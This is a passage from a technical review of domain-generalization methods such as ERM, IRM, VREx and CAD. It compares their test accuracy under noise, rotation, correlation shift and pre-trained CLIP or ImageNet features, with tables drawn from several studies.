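| ERM | 77.8% ± 2.8 | 47.7% ± 5.2 | 26.5% ± 5.0 |
| IRM | 78.7% ± 2.4 | 57.6% ± 8.2 | 38.0% ± 11.3 |
| VREx | 90.1% ± 1.7 | 74.3% ± 5.6 | 53.4% ± 6.4 |
| CAD | 94.1% ± 1.0 | 78.7% ± 3.1 | 58.6% ± 4.0 |
| IB-IRM | 86.1% ± 5.6 | 68.9% ± 9.7 | 54.6% ± 13.3 |
| GroupDRO | 74.0% ± 1.7 | 50.3% ± 5.7 | 29.9% ± 8.4 |
| Mixup | 93.2% ± 0.4 | 84.1% ± 2.3 | 69.2% ± 1.9 |
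| SD | 81.7% ± 1.2 | 57.7% ± 2.3 | 35.7% ± 2.1 |
| RSC | 84.3% ± 4.6 | 61.4% ± 7.2 | 39.6% ± 7.1 |

CAD's lead over ERM grows from 16 points at degree 4 to 31 at degree 5 and 32 at degree 6. VREx's lead grows from 12 points at degree 4 to 27 at degrees 5 and 6. These differences are much larger than the variation between models.

IRM leads ERM by 1 point at degree 4, 10 at degree 5 and 12 at degree 6, but its results vary widely across its three models. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the three models, the lead is less than two standard errors at each of these degrees.

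Mixup has the highest accuracy at degrees 5 and 6, and beats ERM by 43 points at degree 6. A method can therefore resist noise without penalising differences between environments. Mixup may do well because its blended images contain parts of a second digit, so a network that relied on one small detail would often predict wrongly in training.

Choosing the best three models at degree 4 favours VREx over ERM because the VREx models vary more. The 20 ERM models differ in little more than their random initial weights, while the 20 VREx models also differ in penalty weight, which ERM does not have.

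### The lead disappears in ResNet-50

| ResNet-50, test accuracy | Degree 4 | Degree 5 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.4% ± 0.3 | 84.0% ± 5.5 | 54.8% ± 14.6 |
| IRM | 95.7% ± 0.8 | 82.4% ± 1.3 | 56.6% ± 6.8 |
| VREx | 64.6% ± 1.7 | 32.1% ± 2.3 | 17.4% ± 0.9 |
| CAD | 78.8% ± 19.6 | 50.6% ± 22.0 | 30.5% ± 13.1 |
| IB-IRM | 91.0% ± 2.9 | 59.5% ± 12.0 | 30.1% ± 12.3 |
| GroupDRO | 82.4% ± 9.0 | 53.1% ± 17.7 | 30.5% ± 10.4 |
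| Mixup | 85.4% ± 3.7 | 49.2% ± 16.2 | 26.6% ± 13.2 |
| SD | 97.8% ± 0.4 | 92.4% ± 2.1 | 76.5% ± 6.0 |
| RSC | 88.4% ± 4.0 | 64.6% ± 8.6 | 39.2% ± 8.0 |

At degree 4, ERM is 20 points more accurate with ResNet-50 than with the CNN, and at degree 5 it is 36 points more accurate. VREx and CAD are less accurate with ResNet-50 at every degree in the table, so with that network VREx trails ERM by 33, 52 and 37 points at degrees 4, 5 and 6, and CAD trails by 19, 33 and 24. IRM stays within 2 points of ERM. Only SD is clearly better than ERM, and it does not use the division into environments.

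Memorisation could explain why an advantage disappears, because a network with 25 million parameters can fit two easy training environments almost perfectly. The IRM and VREx penalties would then have little effect, and both methods would behave like ERM, as IRM does here. Memorisation does not explain why VREx is so much worse than ERM.

VREx's result is also odd because a VREx model with a very small penalty weight is almost an ERM model. If the random search included small weights, a few of the 20 models should have come close to ERM's 97.4%, yet the best three cluster tightly around 64.6%. Some detail of the training procedure may have lowered all the models' scores, so the result is weak evidence about equal risk as a principle.

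CAD's three models vary far more. They average 78.8% with a spread of 19.6 points, which implies that at least one reached about 90%. CAD can therefore work with ResNet-50, but it did so in few of the 20 settings.

The two networks differed in more than size. Li and colleagues enlarged the digits to 224 by 224 pixels for ResNet-50 and allowed it 10,000 training steps, compared with 5,000 for the CNN. They note that larger networks help, but do not explain why the order of the methods reverses. Varying the number of parameters while keeping the image size and number of training steps fixed would show whether capacity is the cause.

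### Selection without the noisier images

Choosing the best models at degree 4 requires labelled images with that much noise, which may not be available. An appendix table from Li and colleagues also gives results for models chosen by their accuracy at degree 1, the noise level of one of the training environments, so the choice requires no knowledge of the heavier noise. Judging by its scores, the table appears to cover the small CNN. It also includes CausIRL, which the main comparison leaves out.

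| Test accuracy, selected at degree 1 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Degree 5 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 | Degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.2% | 97.4% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 27.9% | 15.7% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| IRM | 98.7% | 97.5% | 85.2% | 56.4% | 27.5% | 13.3% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| VREx | 99.1% | 97.7% | 85.3% | 55.5% | 26.8% | 15.0% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| CAD | 99.3% | 98.6% | 95.9% | 79.4% | 50.3% | 27.9% | 15.1% | 12.4% |
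| CondCAD | 99.2% | 98.8% | 94.9% | 79.3% | 53.3% | 32.0% | 15.7% | 12.3% |
| CORAL | 99.4% | 98.2% | 92.8% | 66.1% | 33.1% | 14.8% | 10.4% | 9.9% |
| CausIRL with CORAL | 99.5% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 76.6% | 46.6% | 27.1% | 12.8% | 11.3% |
| MMD | 99.3% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 85.1% | 62.5% | 41.3% | 20.2% | 15.6% |
| CausIRL with MMD | 99.2% | 98.8% | 94.5% | 79.2% | 53.4% | 32.9% | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Mixup | 99.4% | 98.2% | 95.1% | 85.3% | 69.1% | 51.8% | 28.4% | 19.3% |

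IRM and VREx now match ERM at every degree of noise. VREx's 12-point lead at degree 4 in the main comparison came from choosing models at that degree.

CAD and both versions of CausIRL keep a large lead over ERM, which is 21 to 24 points at degree 4. Their scores vary by 8 to 10 points between models, and ERM's by about the same, so the gap is clear. At degree 5 the variation is up to 16 points, so the size of the lead is much less certain.

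CausIRL with MMD's lead over ERM grows with noise up to degree 5, then shrinks. It is 1 point at degree 2, 9 at degree 3, 24 at degree 4, 26 at degree 5, 17 at degree 6 and 2 at degree 10. The lead is small at low noise because ERM is still accurate, and at the highest noise because both methods are close to 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten digits. A benchmark with only degree 2 or only degree 10 would show the methods nearly tied and miss the gap of more than 20 points at degrees 4 and 5.

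CausIRL has no consistent effect on accuracy. At degree 4, it raises CORAL's accuracy by 11 points but lowers MMD's by 6, though the MMD scores vary too much to establish a real loss. A small loss is plausible, because with two training environments CausIRL applies the ordinary MMD penalty at about a fifth of its usual weight.

### How much the choice of models matters

ERM's accuracy at degree 4 is 55.4% when models are selected at degree 1 and 77.8% when they are selected at degree 4. VREx's accuracy rises from 55.5% to 90.1%. The test set has 10,000 images, so the sampling error of each score is below half a point and explains almost none of these differences. Models with nearly equal accuracy on the mild noise of degree 1 differ greatly on heavier noise.

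Part of VREx's larger gain comes from the greater variation in its accuracies. In the appendix table, the spread at degree 4 is 9.6 points for ERM and 13.7 for VREx. If the 20 accuracies followed normal distributions with these averages and spreads, the best three would average about 69% for ERM and 76% for VREx, which would account for roughly half of VREx's 12-point lead. The actual scores are higher than these estimates, especially for VREx, which suggests that some penalty weights do produce much more robust networks. Users cannot identify these weights by validating on the training environments.

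In Colored MNIST, ignoring colour lowered a model's validation accuracy, but relying on features that resist noise does not. CAD reaches 99.3% at degree 1 and ERM 99.2%, so accuracy on training-like data gives no reason to reject CAD's more robust models.

### Comparison with the theory of covariate shift

Added noise is a form of covariate shift, for which Ahuja and colleagues' theorem gives ERM and IRM the same target. IRM's results fit this prediction. After selection at degree 1, IRM is within 3 points of ERM at every degree, and after selection at degree 4, it is within 2 points in ResNet-50. The only partial exception is IRM's possible lead in the CNN.

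The theorem assumes that every possible input can occur in each environment, which isn't true of NoisyMNIST because clean images never contain noise. It also concerns the best prediction for inputs that the training data cover. Two networks can agree on those inputs and disagree on an image at degree 4, which neither has learned to classify. The theorem is therefore consistent with the large gap between CAD and ERM.

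VREx has little to penalise here, because both training environments are so easy that their losses hardly differ, even though noise makes digits harder to read and should raise the loss in the noisier environment. The ERM models selected at degree 1 misclassified 1.3% of test images at degree 0 and 0.8% at degree 1. The variance of these two error rates is about 0.000006, compared with 0.0025 for the colour-only classifier in Colored MNIST. Even a penalty weight of 1,000 would add less than 0.01 to an objective based on error rates.

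A feature-matching penalty can act on the variance that noise adds to the features even when the network classifies every training image correctly. Ignoring clipping, noise adds 16 times as much variance to a weighted sum of pixels at degree 4 as at degree 1, and 36 times as much at degree 6. A network that becomes less sensitive to the small difference in noise during training is therefore also less affected by the larger noise at test.

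Label-conditional matching should work equally well here, and CAD and CondCAD do score almost the same at degree 4, with 79.4% and 79.3%.

Matching does not always help, though. DANN, the adversarial method, scores 55.4% at degree 4, the same as ERM, and its label-conditional version, CDANN, scores 63.7%. Both are about 2 points less accurate than ERM on mild noise, which may reflect the instability of adversarial training. CORAL is only 11 points more accurate than ERM at degree 4 and has lost that advantage by degree 6. The network may have reduced CORAL's penalty partly by rescaling its features.

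### Attention maps of ERM and CAD

Li and colleagues looked for the cause of these differences with Grad-CAM, which highlights the areas of an image that contribute most to a network's prediction. It weights the network's internal feature maps by how strongly the score of the predicted class responds to each. They applied it to the best ERM model and the best CAD model. When selection used the worst degree, ERM was the worst method at degree 10 and CAD was the best.

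The maps cover randomly chosen digits from degrees 0 and 7. Li and colleagues found that the ERM model relied on small local details and the CAD model on the overall structure of the digit. They conclude that ERM learns whichever features predict best in training, whether or not they are robust. In NoisyMNIST these are local details, which work well until the noise is strong enough to make them useless.

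This explanation fits both the calculation for nine neighbouring pixels and the sharp fall in ERM's accuracy between degrees 3 and 5. But the maps cover only two selected models and a few images, and they do not show which property of a highlighted area the network used. A stronger test would remove fine detail from the images while keeping the overall shape, then check whether ERM loses more accuracy than CAD.

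The ResNet-50 results also limit the claim. With that network, ERM reached 97.4% at degree 4 and did much better than CAD, so ERM does not always learn features that fail at this level of noise. The features it learns must depend on the network as well as the training data.

According to Li and colleagues, ERM fails here because noise breaks a spurious correlation between local details and labels. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the reversed colours indicate the wrong label, so a classifier that relies on colour scores far below chance. Noise makes details unreadable without indicating any particular wrong digit, so ERM's accuracy falls to chance and stays there.

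### Rankings that change from one degree to the next

Li and colleagues also pooled the models from all methods, picked the five most accurate at each degree of noise, and tracked each group's accuracy across the other degrees. Models that were best under mild noise were often much worse than others under stronger noise. The accuracy of the group that was best at degree 4 fell by more than 10% at degree 5. The pattern was the same for EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50, although the groups differed less under strong noise.

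In another comparison, they kept the three models of each method that had the highest accuracy at the noise level where they did worst. Some methods behaved like ERM, with high accuracy under mild noise and a steep decline as the noise increased. Others were significantly better than ERM under strong noise but much worse at other levels. A user who chooses such a model for its worst-case accuracy may therefore get lower accuracy on the cleaner images that make up most of their data.

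On LowLightCIFAR10, too, the models that did best at one degree of shift did not necessarily do best at stronger ones. The dataset contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as birds and ships. Li and colleagues darkened the photographs and added shot noise, the random grain that becomes more visible when little light reaches a camera. This is closer to what happens to real pictures, and each degree of shift changes both brightness and noise.

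*Beyond Static Evaluations of* (2023), another version of the same study, adds preliminary experiments with impulse noise, which replaces individual pixels with extreme values. When the noise was stronger in testing than in training, the results largely matched those for Gaussian noise.

### More training environments

Adding noisier training environments helped on both NoisyMNIST and LowLightCIFAR10. In *Beyond Static Evaluations of*, the gaps between the models that were best at different degrees of shift narrowed only slowly and remained large. The specialised methods' advantage over ERM also shrank as the number of training environments grew.

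Each additional training environment made the training data more varied and also brought them closer to the test data. Training on degrees 0 to 4 includes noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, so degree 5 is one step beyond the training data instead of four. ERM benefits directly from these noisier examples, because a feature that fails under that noise raises its training loss. The experiments do not separate this effect from the effect of larger differences between the training environments, so they do not show that invariance methods gain nothing from more varied environments.

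An experiment could isolate the effect of noise differences between environments by keeping the average noise variance the same. For example, one training set could have two environments with a noise standard deviation of 0.16 each, and another could have one clean environment and one with a standard deviation of 0.23. The average variance is about 0.026 in both sets, but only the second has a noise difference between environments for a matching penalty to reduce. The pooled data would still differ because the first set has no clean images, so the experiment would also need ERM as a control.

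### Training on strong noise and testing on mild noise

A user who can generate the expected noise can train on very noisy images instead of using an invariance penalty. Li and colleagues tested this by using ERM to train models on clean data plus one strongly shifted environment. They compared these with models trained on clean data plus a mildly shifted environment, and with models trained on clean data alone. They averaged each result over 20 models.

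On NoisyMNIST, models that were more robust to strong noise were generally also more robust to mild noise. This makes sense because a feature that remains predictive under noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 should also be predictive at 0.4. For this type of shift, training on one very noisy environment may make a model robust across the whole range, without data from every noise level.

Rotation gave a different result. Li and colleagues' version of RotatedMNIST turns the digits by 0 to 80 degrees in steps of 10. Training on upright digits and strongly rotated ones did not guarantee good accuracy at the angles between them. At the mildest rotations, the models trained on the strongest rotation could be less accurate than models trained only on upright digits. The two network architectures gave largely the same result, and the more complex one did not come close to closing the gap.

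This is probably because a network can learn upright and strongly rotated digits as separate patterns, neither of which matches a digit turned by 40 degrees. Li and colleagues' version of Rotated MNIST leaves a wide gap in the middle of its training angles. The DomainBed version is much easier because its training angles are only 15 degrees apart and most test angles fall between two of them, which helps explain why ERM already reaches about 98% there.

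Invariance methods had more room to improve on ERM in this setting, but their gains were small. On RotatedMNIST, with models selected on held-out training data, most of the specialised methods modestly improved accuracy at the milder angles. *Beyond Static Evaluations of* reports that only some methods improved on ERM on the other two datasets, and by a very small margin.

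## Larger images, real datasets and pre-trained models

Invariance methods have made their largest gains over ERM on small digit images, where the experimenter changed only one thing, such as colour or noise. Photographs differ in many ways at once, and networks trained on them usually start from weights learned on another large dataset. In most comparisons on real images, IRM and VREx score close to ERM, and the choice of starting weights or data augmentation often matters more than the penalty these methods add.

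### Estimating the type of shift

In Colored MNIST the experimenter sets the colour flip rate, but a collection of photographs has no such setting. Ye and colleagues estimate its diversity shift and correlation shift in four steps:

1. Train a network to guess whether an image comes from the training data or the test data. The network receives the image's label as well as the image.
2. Keep the features that the network has learned, which are eight numbers for each image.
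3. Estimate how common each combination of feature values is in the two datasets.
4. Count values that are almost absent from one dataset towards diversity shift, and the remaining values towards correlation shift.

The network needs the label in step 1 because colour alone does not identify the environment in Colored MNIST, as discussed in the section on CAD and CausIRL.

To check the procedure, Ye and colleagues applied it to versions of Colored MNIST with one training environment, which had a flip rate of 0.1. For test rates of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, they estimated correlation shifts of 0.18, 0.34, 0.48 and 0.67. The formula in the background section gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the estimates rise with the true shift but are 10% to 20% too low. MMD, which does not use labels, was 0.01 or below for all four test rates.

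The estimates also depend on the network. On standard Colored MNIST, Ye and colleagues obtained correlation shifts of 0.58 to 0.68 with ResNet-18, and 0.82 to 0.98 with EfficientNet-b0 after its longest training. Some of their estimates of diversity shift for PACS exceeded 1, its theoretical maximum. The procedure can show which type of shift dominates a dataset, but small differences between datasets mean little.

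### IRM and VREx under each type of shift

Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 other methods on seven datasets. These include NICO, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles in settings such as snow and forest, and a different version of CelebA from those described earlier. The task in this version is to predict hair colour, which is correlated with gender in the training data. The table gives the estimated shifts and test accuracies.

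| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | ERM | IRM | VREx | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 81.5% | 81.1% | 81.8% | 81.7% |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 | 63.3% | 63.0% | 63.5% | 63.8% |
| TerraIncognita | 0.92 | 0.00 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 40.7% | 38.3% |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 94.7% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 | 29.9% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 50.7% |
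| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 | 72.1% | 73.3% | 71.5% | 68.9% |

Only Colored MNIST shows a large gain for IRM or VREx. On the other six datasets, both are within 2 points of ERM. The gains on Colored MNIST depend on selecting models with data from the test environment, which Ye and colleagues did for that dataset and for CelebA.

The size of a shift does not predict how hard a dataset is. TerraIncognita and Camelyon17 both have a diversity shift near the maximum, but ERM's accuracy is 43% on one and 95% on the other. (The estimate of 1.07 for Camelyon17 has an error of 0.80, so it is very uncertain.)

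Ye and colleagues give each method a ranking score. A method gains a point for each dataset where its result is above ERM's error bar and loses a point for each where its result is below. VREx gets −1 on the four datasets with diversity shift and +1 on the three with correlation shift, while IRM gets −1 and 0. They conclude from such scores that no method consistently beats ERM on both types of shift.

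This score gives too much weight to tiny differences. ERM's error bar on PACS rounds to zero, so VREx gains a full point there for a lead of 0.3 percentage points. MMD gets +2 under diversity shift, the joint highest score, although its accuracy is below ERM's by 4 percentage points on TerraIncognita and is also lower on average. VREx's +1 under correlation shift comes entirely from Colored MNIST.

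### Why correlation shift alone is not enough

CelebA and NICO resemble Colored MNIST in design, with two training environments and a spurious feature whose relation to the label changes at test time. An important difference between the three datasets is the error rate of a rule that uses only the spurious feature (colour, gender or setting). The table gives this rate for each dataset, based on the group sizes that Ye and colleagues list.

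| Dataset | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment | Variance of the two training errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10% | 20% | 90% | 0.0025 |
| CelebA | 3.8% | 7.6% | 50% | 0.00036 |
| NICO | 2.4% | 4.9% | 90% | 0.00015 |

NICO's test environment reverses the spurious feature as thoroughly as Colored MNIST's does, but NICO's training environments are much more alike. The variance that VREx penalises is about 17 times smaller in NICO and 7 times smaller in CelebA than in Colored MNIST, so a given penalty weight has much less effect.

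ERM also needs the penalty less on these two datasets. Ye and colleagues did not randomly flip labels in them, so a network that recognises the animal or the hair colour can do better than one that uses the shortcut. ERM reached 72% on NICO, where a rule based on the setting would score 10%. Some of its errors probably come from the difficulty of the task itself, because the network started from random weights and had only about 3,300 training photographs.

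Ye and colleagues selected models for NICO on a separate environment in which animals and vehicles are equally common in every setting, equivalent to a flip rate of 0.5 in Colored MNIST. IRM's lead on NICO was still only 1.2 points, well within its error of 2.1. So better selection does not guarantee a gain when the training environments are this similar.

Some real datasets have no standard division into training environments, which methods such as IRM need. One is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ye and colleagues estimated a correlation shift of 0.49 between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a later test set that looks almost the same, but they could not run methods such as IRM. They tried three methods that don't need environments, and all three scored below ERM's 32.4%.

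### Augmentation and pre-training

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets. They describe each image by attributes, such as an object's shape and colour. One attribute is the label, and a second is a nuisance that the model should ignore. They built three kinds of shift:

- **Spurious correlation:** the nuisance goes with the label in training, apart from a small number $N$ of images in which the two are independent.
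- **Low-data drift:** some values of the nuisance appear in only $N$ training images.
- **Unseen data shift:** some values do not appear in training at all.

The four controlled datasets show simple shapes, toys or objects on a robot arm, and every combination of the two attributes is equally common in their test sets. The other two datasets are Camelyon17 and iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs.

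The best method depended on the type of shift. Under spurious correlation, learned data augmentation did best. It uses a second network to redraw each image with a different value of the nuisance attribute, such as another colour. Under low-data drift, pre-training on ImageNet did best. Under unseen data shift, pre-training and simple augmentation (random crops and colour changes) did consistently well.

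Wiles and colleagues found that IRM, CORAL, DANN and two related methods gave limited improvements. DANN did best of the five, mainly under low-data drift and unseen data shift, but it was rarely much better than simple augmentation. They did not test VREx, CAD or CausIRL.

Several design choices made gains from invariance methods less likely. The baseline was stronger than plain ERM because it sampled rare combinations of attributes more often, which already weakens a spurious correlation. The largest IRM penalty weight was 10, below the roughly 19 needed for IRM to favour shape over colour in the Colored MNIST example. In the spurious correlation tests, Wiles and colleagues selected models on held-out training data, which favours models that rely on the shortcut.

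Feature matching also conflicts with accuracy in their spurious-correlation setting, because the matched groups have different class proportions. With three colours and three shapes, where nearly all objects of a given colour have the same shape, a classifier using perfectly matched features can correctly classify only about a third of the correlated images. Sampling rare combinations more often reduces this conflict but also removes the correlation that the penalty was meant to counteract.

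Wiles and colleagues also tested label noise and smaller training sets, both under low-data drift. Label noise had little effect on how the methods ranked, unlike in Colored MNIST. With less data, simple augmentation did poorly, while pre-training and learned augmentation still worked.

Augmentation helps only if it changes something irrelevant to the label. Random colour changes were essential on two of the controlled datasets but reduced accuracy on the stained tissue images of Camelyon17. Accuracy also depends on which attribute is the label, and all methods scored almost 100% when the task was to name an object's colour and the unseen attribute was its shape.

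### Where the errors come from

A low test accuracy can mean that the features are poor or that the final classifier uses good features badly. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate these cases by measuring four error rates:

1. The trained model's error in the training environments.
2. The error of the best linear classifier that anyone could fit to the features of the test images.
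3. The test error of the best single classifier for training and test images together.
4. The trained model's actual test error.

Suppose these are 2%, 5%, 15% and 40%. Then 2 points of the test error come from underfitting and 3 from test features that do not separate the classes. Another 10 points arise because the features of training and test images are arranged differently, and the last 25 because training produced the wrong classifier.

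Unlike the standard Colored MNIST, their version gives each digit a random colour code in each environment, so the test colours are new and the shift is closer to diversity shift than to a reversal. Every method, including ERM, learned features that looked alike across the training environments but not in a new one, where error rates were usually above 80%. The classes remained easy to separate, so the errors came from misaligned features and the wrong classifier.

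One exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between the features and the environment, given the label. At a penalty weight near 1, its features also matched in the new environment, and its error there fell to 9%, the same as in training. Larger weights made the features collapse. Larger networks trained with this method fitted the training data better, but their features matched less well in the new environment. That may be relevant to the poor results of VREx and CAD with ResNet-50 on NoisyMNIST, although the method and the shift are different.

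The pattern was reversed on Camelyon17. Features matched almost as well between the training hospitals and a new hospital as among the training hospitals. For the better models, most of the error arose because the features no longer separated tumours from healthy tissue in the new hospital. How well the features matched was not correlated with the error, so a stronger matching penalty would probably not help.

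Galstyan and colleagues noticed that this separation became unstable as training made the hospitals' features more alike, even with plain ERM. They therefore took a network pre-trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, kept its features fixed, and trained only the final classifier.

| Error on Camelyon17 | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, whole network trained from random weights | 16.4% | 28.7% |
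| ERM, fixed features | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| ERM, fixed features, no weight decay | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| IRM, fixed features | 14.7% | 8.1% |
| GroupDRO, fixed features | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| Spectral decoupling, fixed features | 11.1% | 7.0% |

Using fixed pre-trained features cut ERM's test error from 28.7% to 7.7%, while replacing ERM with IRM slightly increased the error. Removing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, improved ERM more than any invariance penalty did. The first row also uses a different network architecture, so pre-training may not account for the whole gain.

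Wiles and colleagues, by contrast, found that pre-training did not help on Camelyon17. They retrained the whole network afterwards, which could have undone the benefit. Retraining cannot be the full explanation, because Ye and colleagues also retrained a pre-trained network and still reached 94.7% with ERM.

### CLIP and ImageNet features as the shift grows

Fixed features can also fail. To measure how quickly, Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the features of networks trained on ImageNet or by CLIP, and tested it at increasing degrees of shift. They used two architectures, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows accuracy on NoisyMNIST.

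| Features | Training degrees | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 0 | 98.1% | 55.4% | 35.9% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0 | 98.4% | 39.8% | 24.8% | 12.4% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 0 | 98.8% | 89.7% | 71.2% | 31.2% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 0 | 98.4% | 69.7% | 51.7% | 25.6% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 0 and 1 | 97.9% | 95.9% | 86.3% | 41.2% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 0 to 4 | 96.1% | 95.7% | 92.9% | 76.9% |

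On clean digits, CLIP's features are as good as those of a network trained from scratch. At the first level of noise, the accuracy of CLIP with ResNet-50 drops by 43 points. Li and colleagues report that the gap between CLIP and the network trained from scratch grew by more than 40 points in that step and kept growing up to a moderate level of noise.

Adding one noisy environment to the clean training environment raised CLIP's accuracy at degree 1 from 55.4% to 95.9%. CLIP's features therefore still contained the information needed to classify noisy digits, but the classifier trained only on clean images had learned to rely on the wrong features. At degree 4, the classifier trained on both environments reached only 41.2%. In the earlier experiments, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with ERM on the same two degrees reached 97.4% at degree 4, although that figure comes from the best three of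 20 models.

Li and colleagues suggest that CLIP and ImageNet features are sensitive to this noise because it is rare in their training data. Their results for rotation, which is more common in photographs, fit this explanation. Pre-trained features were only slightly worse than networks trained from scratch at mild and moderate angles, and much better at large ones. Even so, the accuracy of a classifier trained on CLIP's ResNet-50 features of upright digits fell from 93.4% at 20 degrees to 69.6% at 40 and 38.0% at 80.

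They also tested photographs of 15 kinds of bird, with added noise or reduced resolution. When trained on clean images, the classifier with ImageNet's ViT-B/32 features was more robust to noise than the one with CLIP's, scoring 89.3% against 72.7% at degree 4 and 61.5% against 27.6% at degree 10. When resolution was reduced, the two sets of ResNet-50 features scored almost the same at degrees 5 and 6 (78.5% and 78.3% at degree 5, where images are about 84 pixels across). ImageNet's features led by 4 points on the original images and by 6 points at degree 10, where images are about 27 pixels across.

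The birds are an easier test for the networks pre-trained on ImageNet because all 15 kinds are ImageNet categories. These networks had probably also been trained on the images that Li and colleagues used to measure accuracy at the training degrees, since those images came from ImageNet's training set. At other degrees, the test images came from its validation set. This may explain why accuracy drops suddenly at the first degree not used in training. With features from the ImageNet ViT-B/32 and training on degrees 0 and 1, accuracy is 98.4% at degree 1 and 92.6% at degree 2. With training on clean images only, the drop comes one degree earlier, from 98.3% at degree 0 to 92.9% at degree 1.

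Li and colleagues fitted all these classifiers by ordinary logistic regression, so the results do not show whether an invariance penalty would slow the decline. Galstyan and colleagues' result for IRM on fixed features and the 0.1-point gain from adding CAD to CLIP with ordinary validation give little reason to expect that it would, but neither test measured accuracy over a range of shift degrees. Li and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Shi and colleagues that used three degrees of spurious correlation. In that study, unsupervised training was generally more robust than supervised training, and its advantage grew with the shift.

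### When a few target images have labels

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ERM often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. The training environments may not be enough to identify the invariant features. Even if they are enough, a model restricted to those features may predict poorly in the environment where it is used, because it ignores other features that still work there.

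They study a setting in which the user has a small number $n_Q$ of labelled examples from the target environment and a set of candidate models, derived from partial causal knowledge, that each use different features. In their example of predicting skin cancer, one candidate uses only causes of the disease and another adds a symptom whose relation to the disease may differ in the new population.

For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the margin, the difference in target risk between a candidate and the best one. With $M$ candidates and enough training data from the other environments, a suitable procedure can exploit the best candidate if the margins are at least of the order of

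$$\frac{\log M}{n_Q}.$$

The procedure also needs a limit on how much the inputs have shifted. When the margin is smaller than this, no algorithm can reliably match the better of two candidates, even with unlimited training data. Simple cross-validation may need a much larger margin, of order $1/\sqrt{n_Q}$.

In linear causal models, larger shifts produce larger margins. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, for example, an ERM predictor trained at flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 has a squared-error loss 0.10 higher than the shape-only predictor's at a test flip rate of 0.4, and 0.61 higher at 0.9. By the formula, telling the two predictors apart takes about six times as many labelled images at 0.4 as at 0.9. Near a flip rate of 0.3 their losses are almost equal, so even a large labelled sample may not show which is better, but choosing the worse one adds very little loss.
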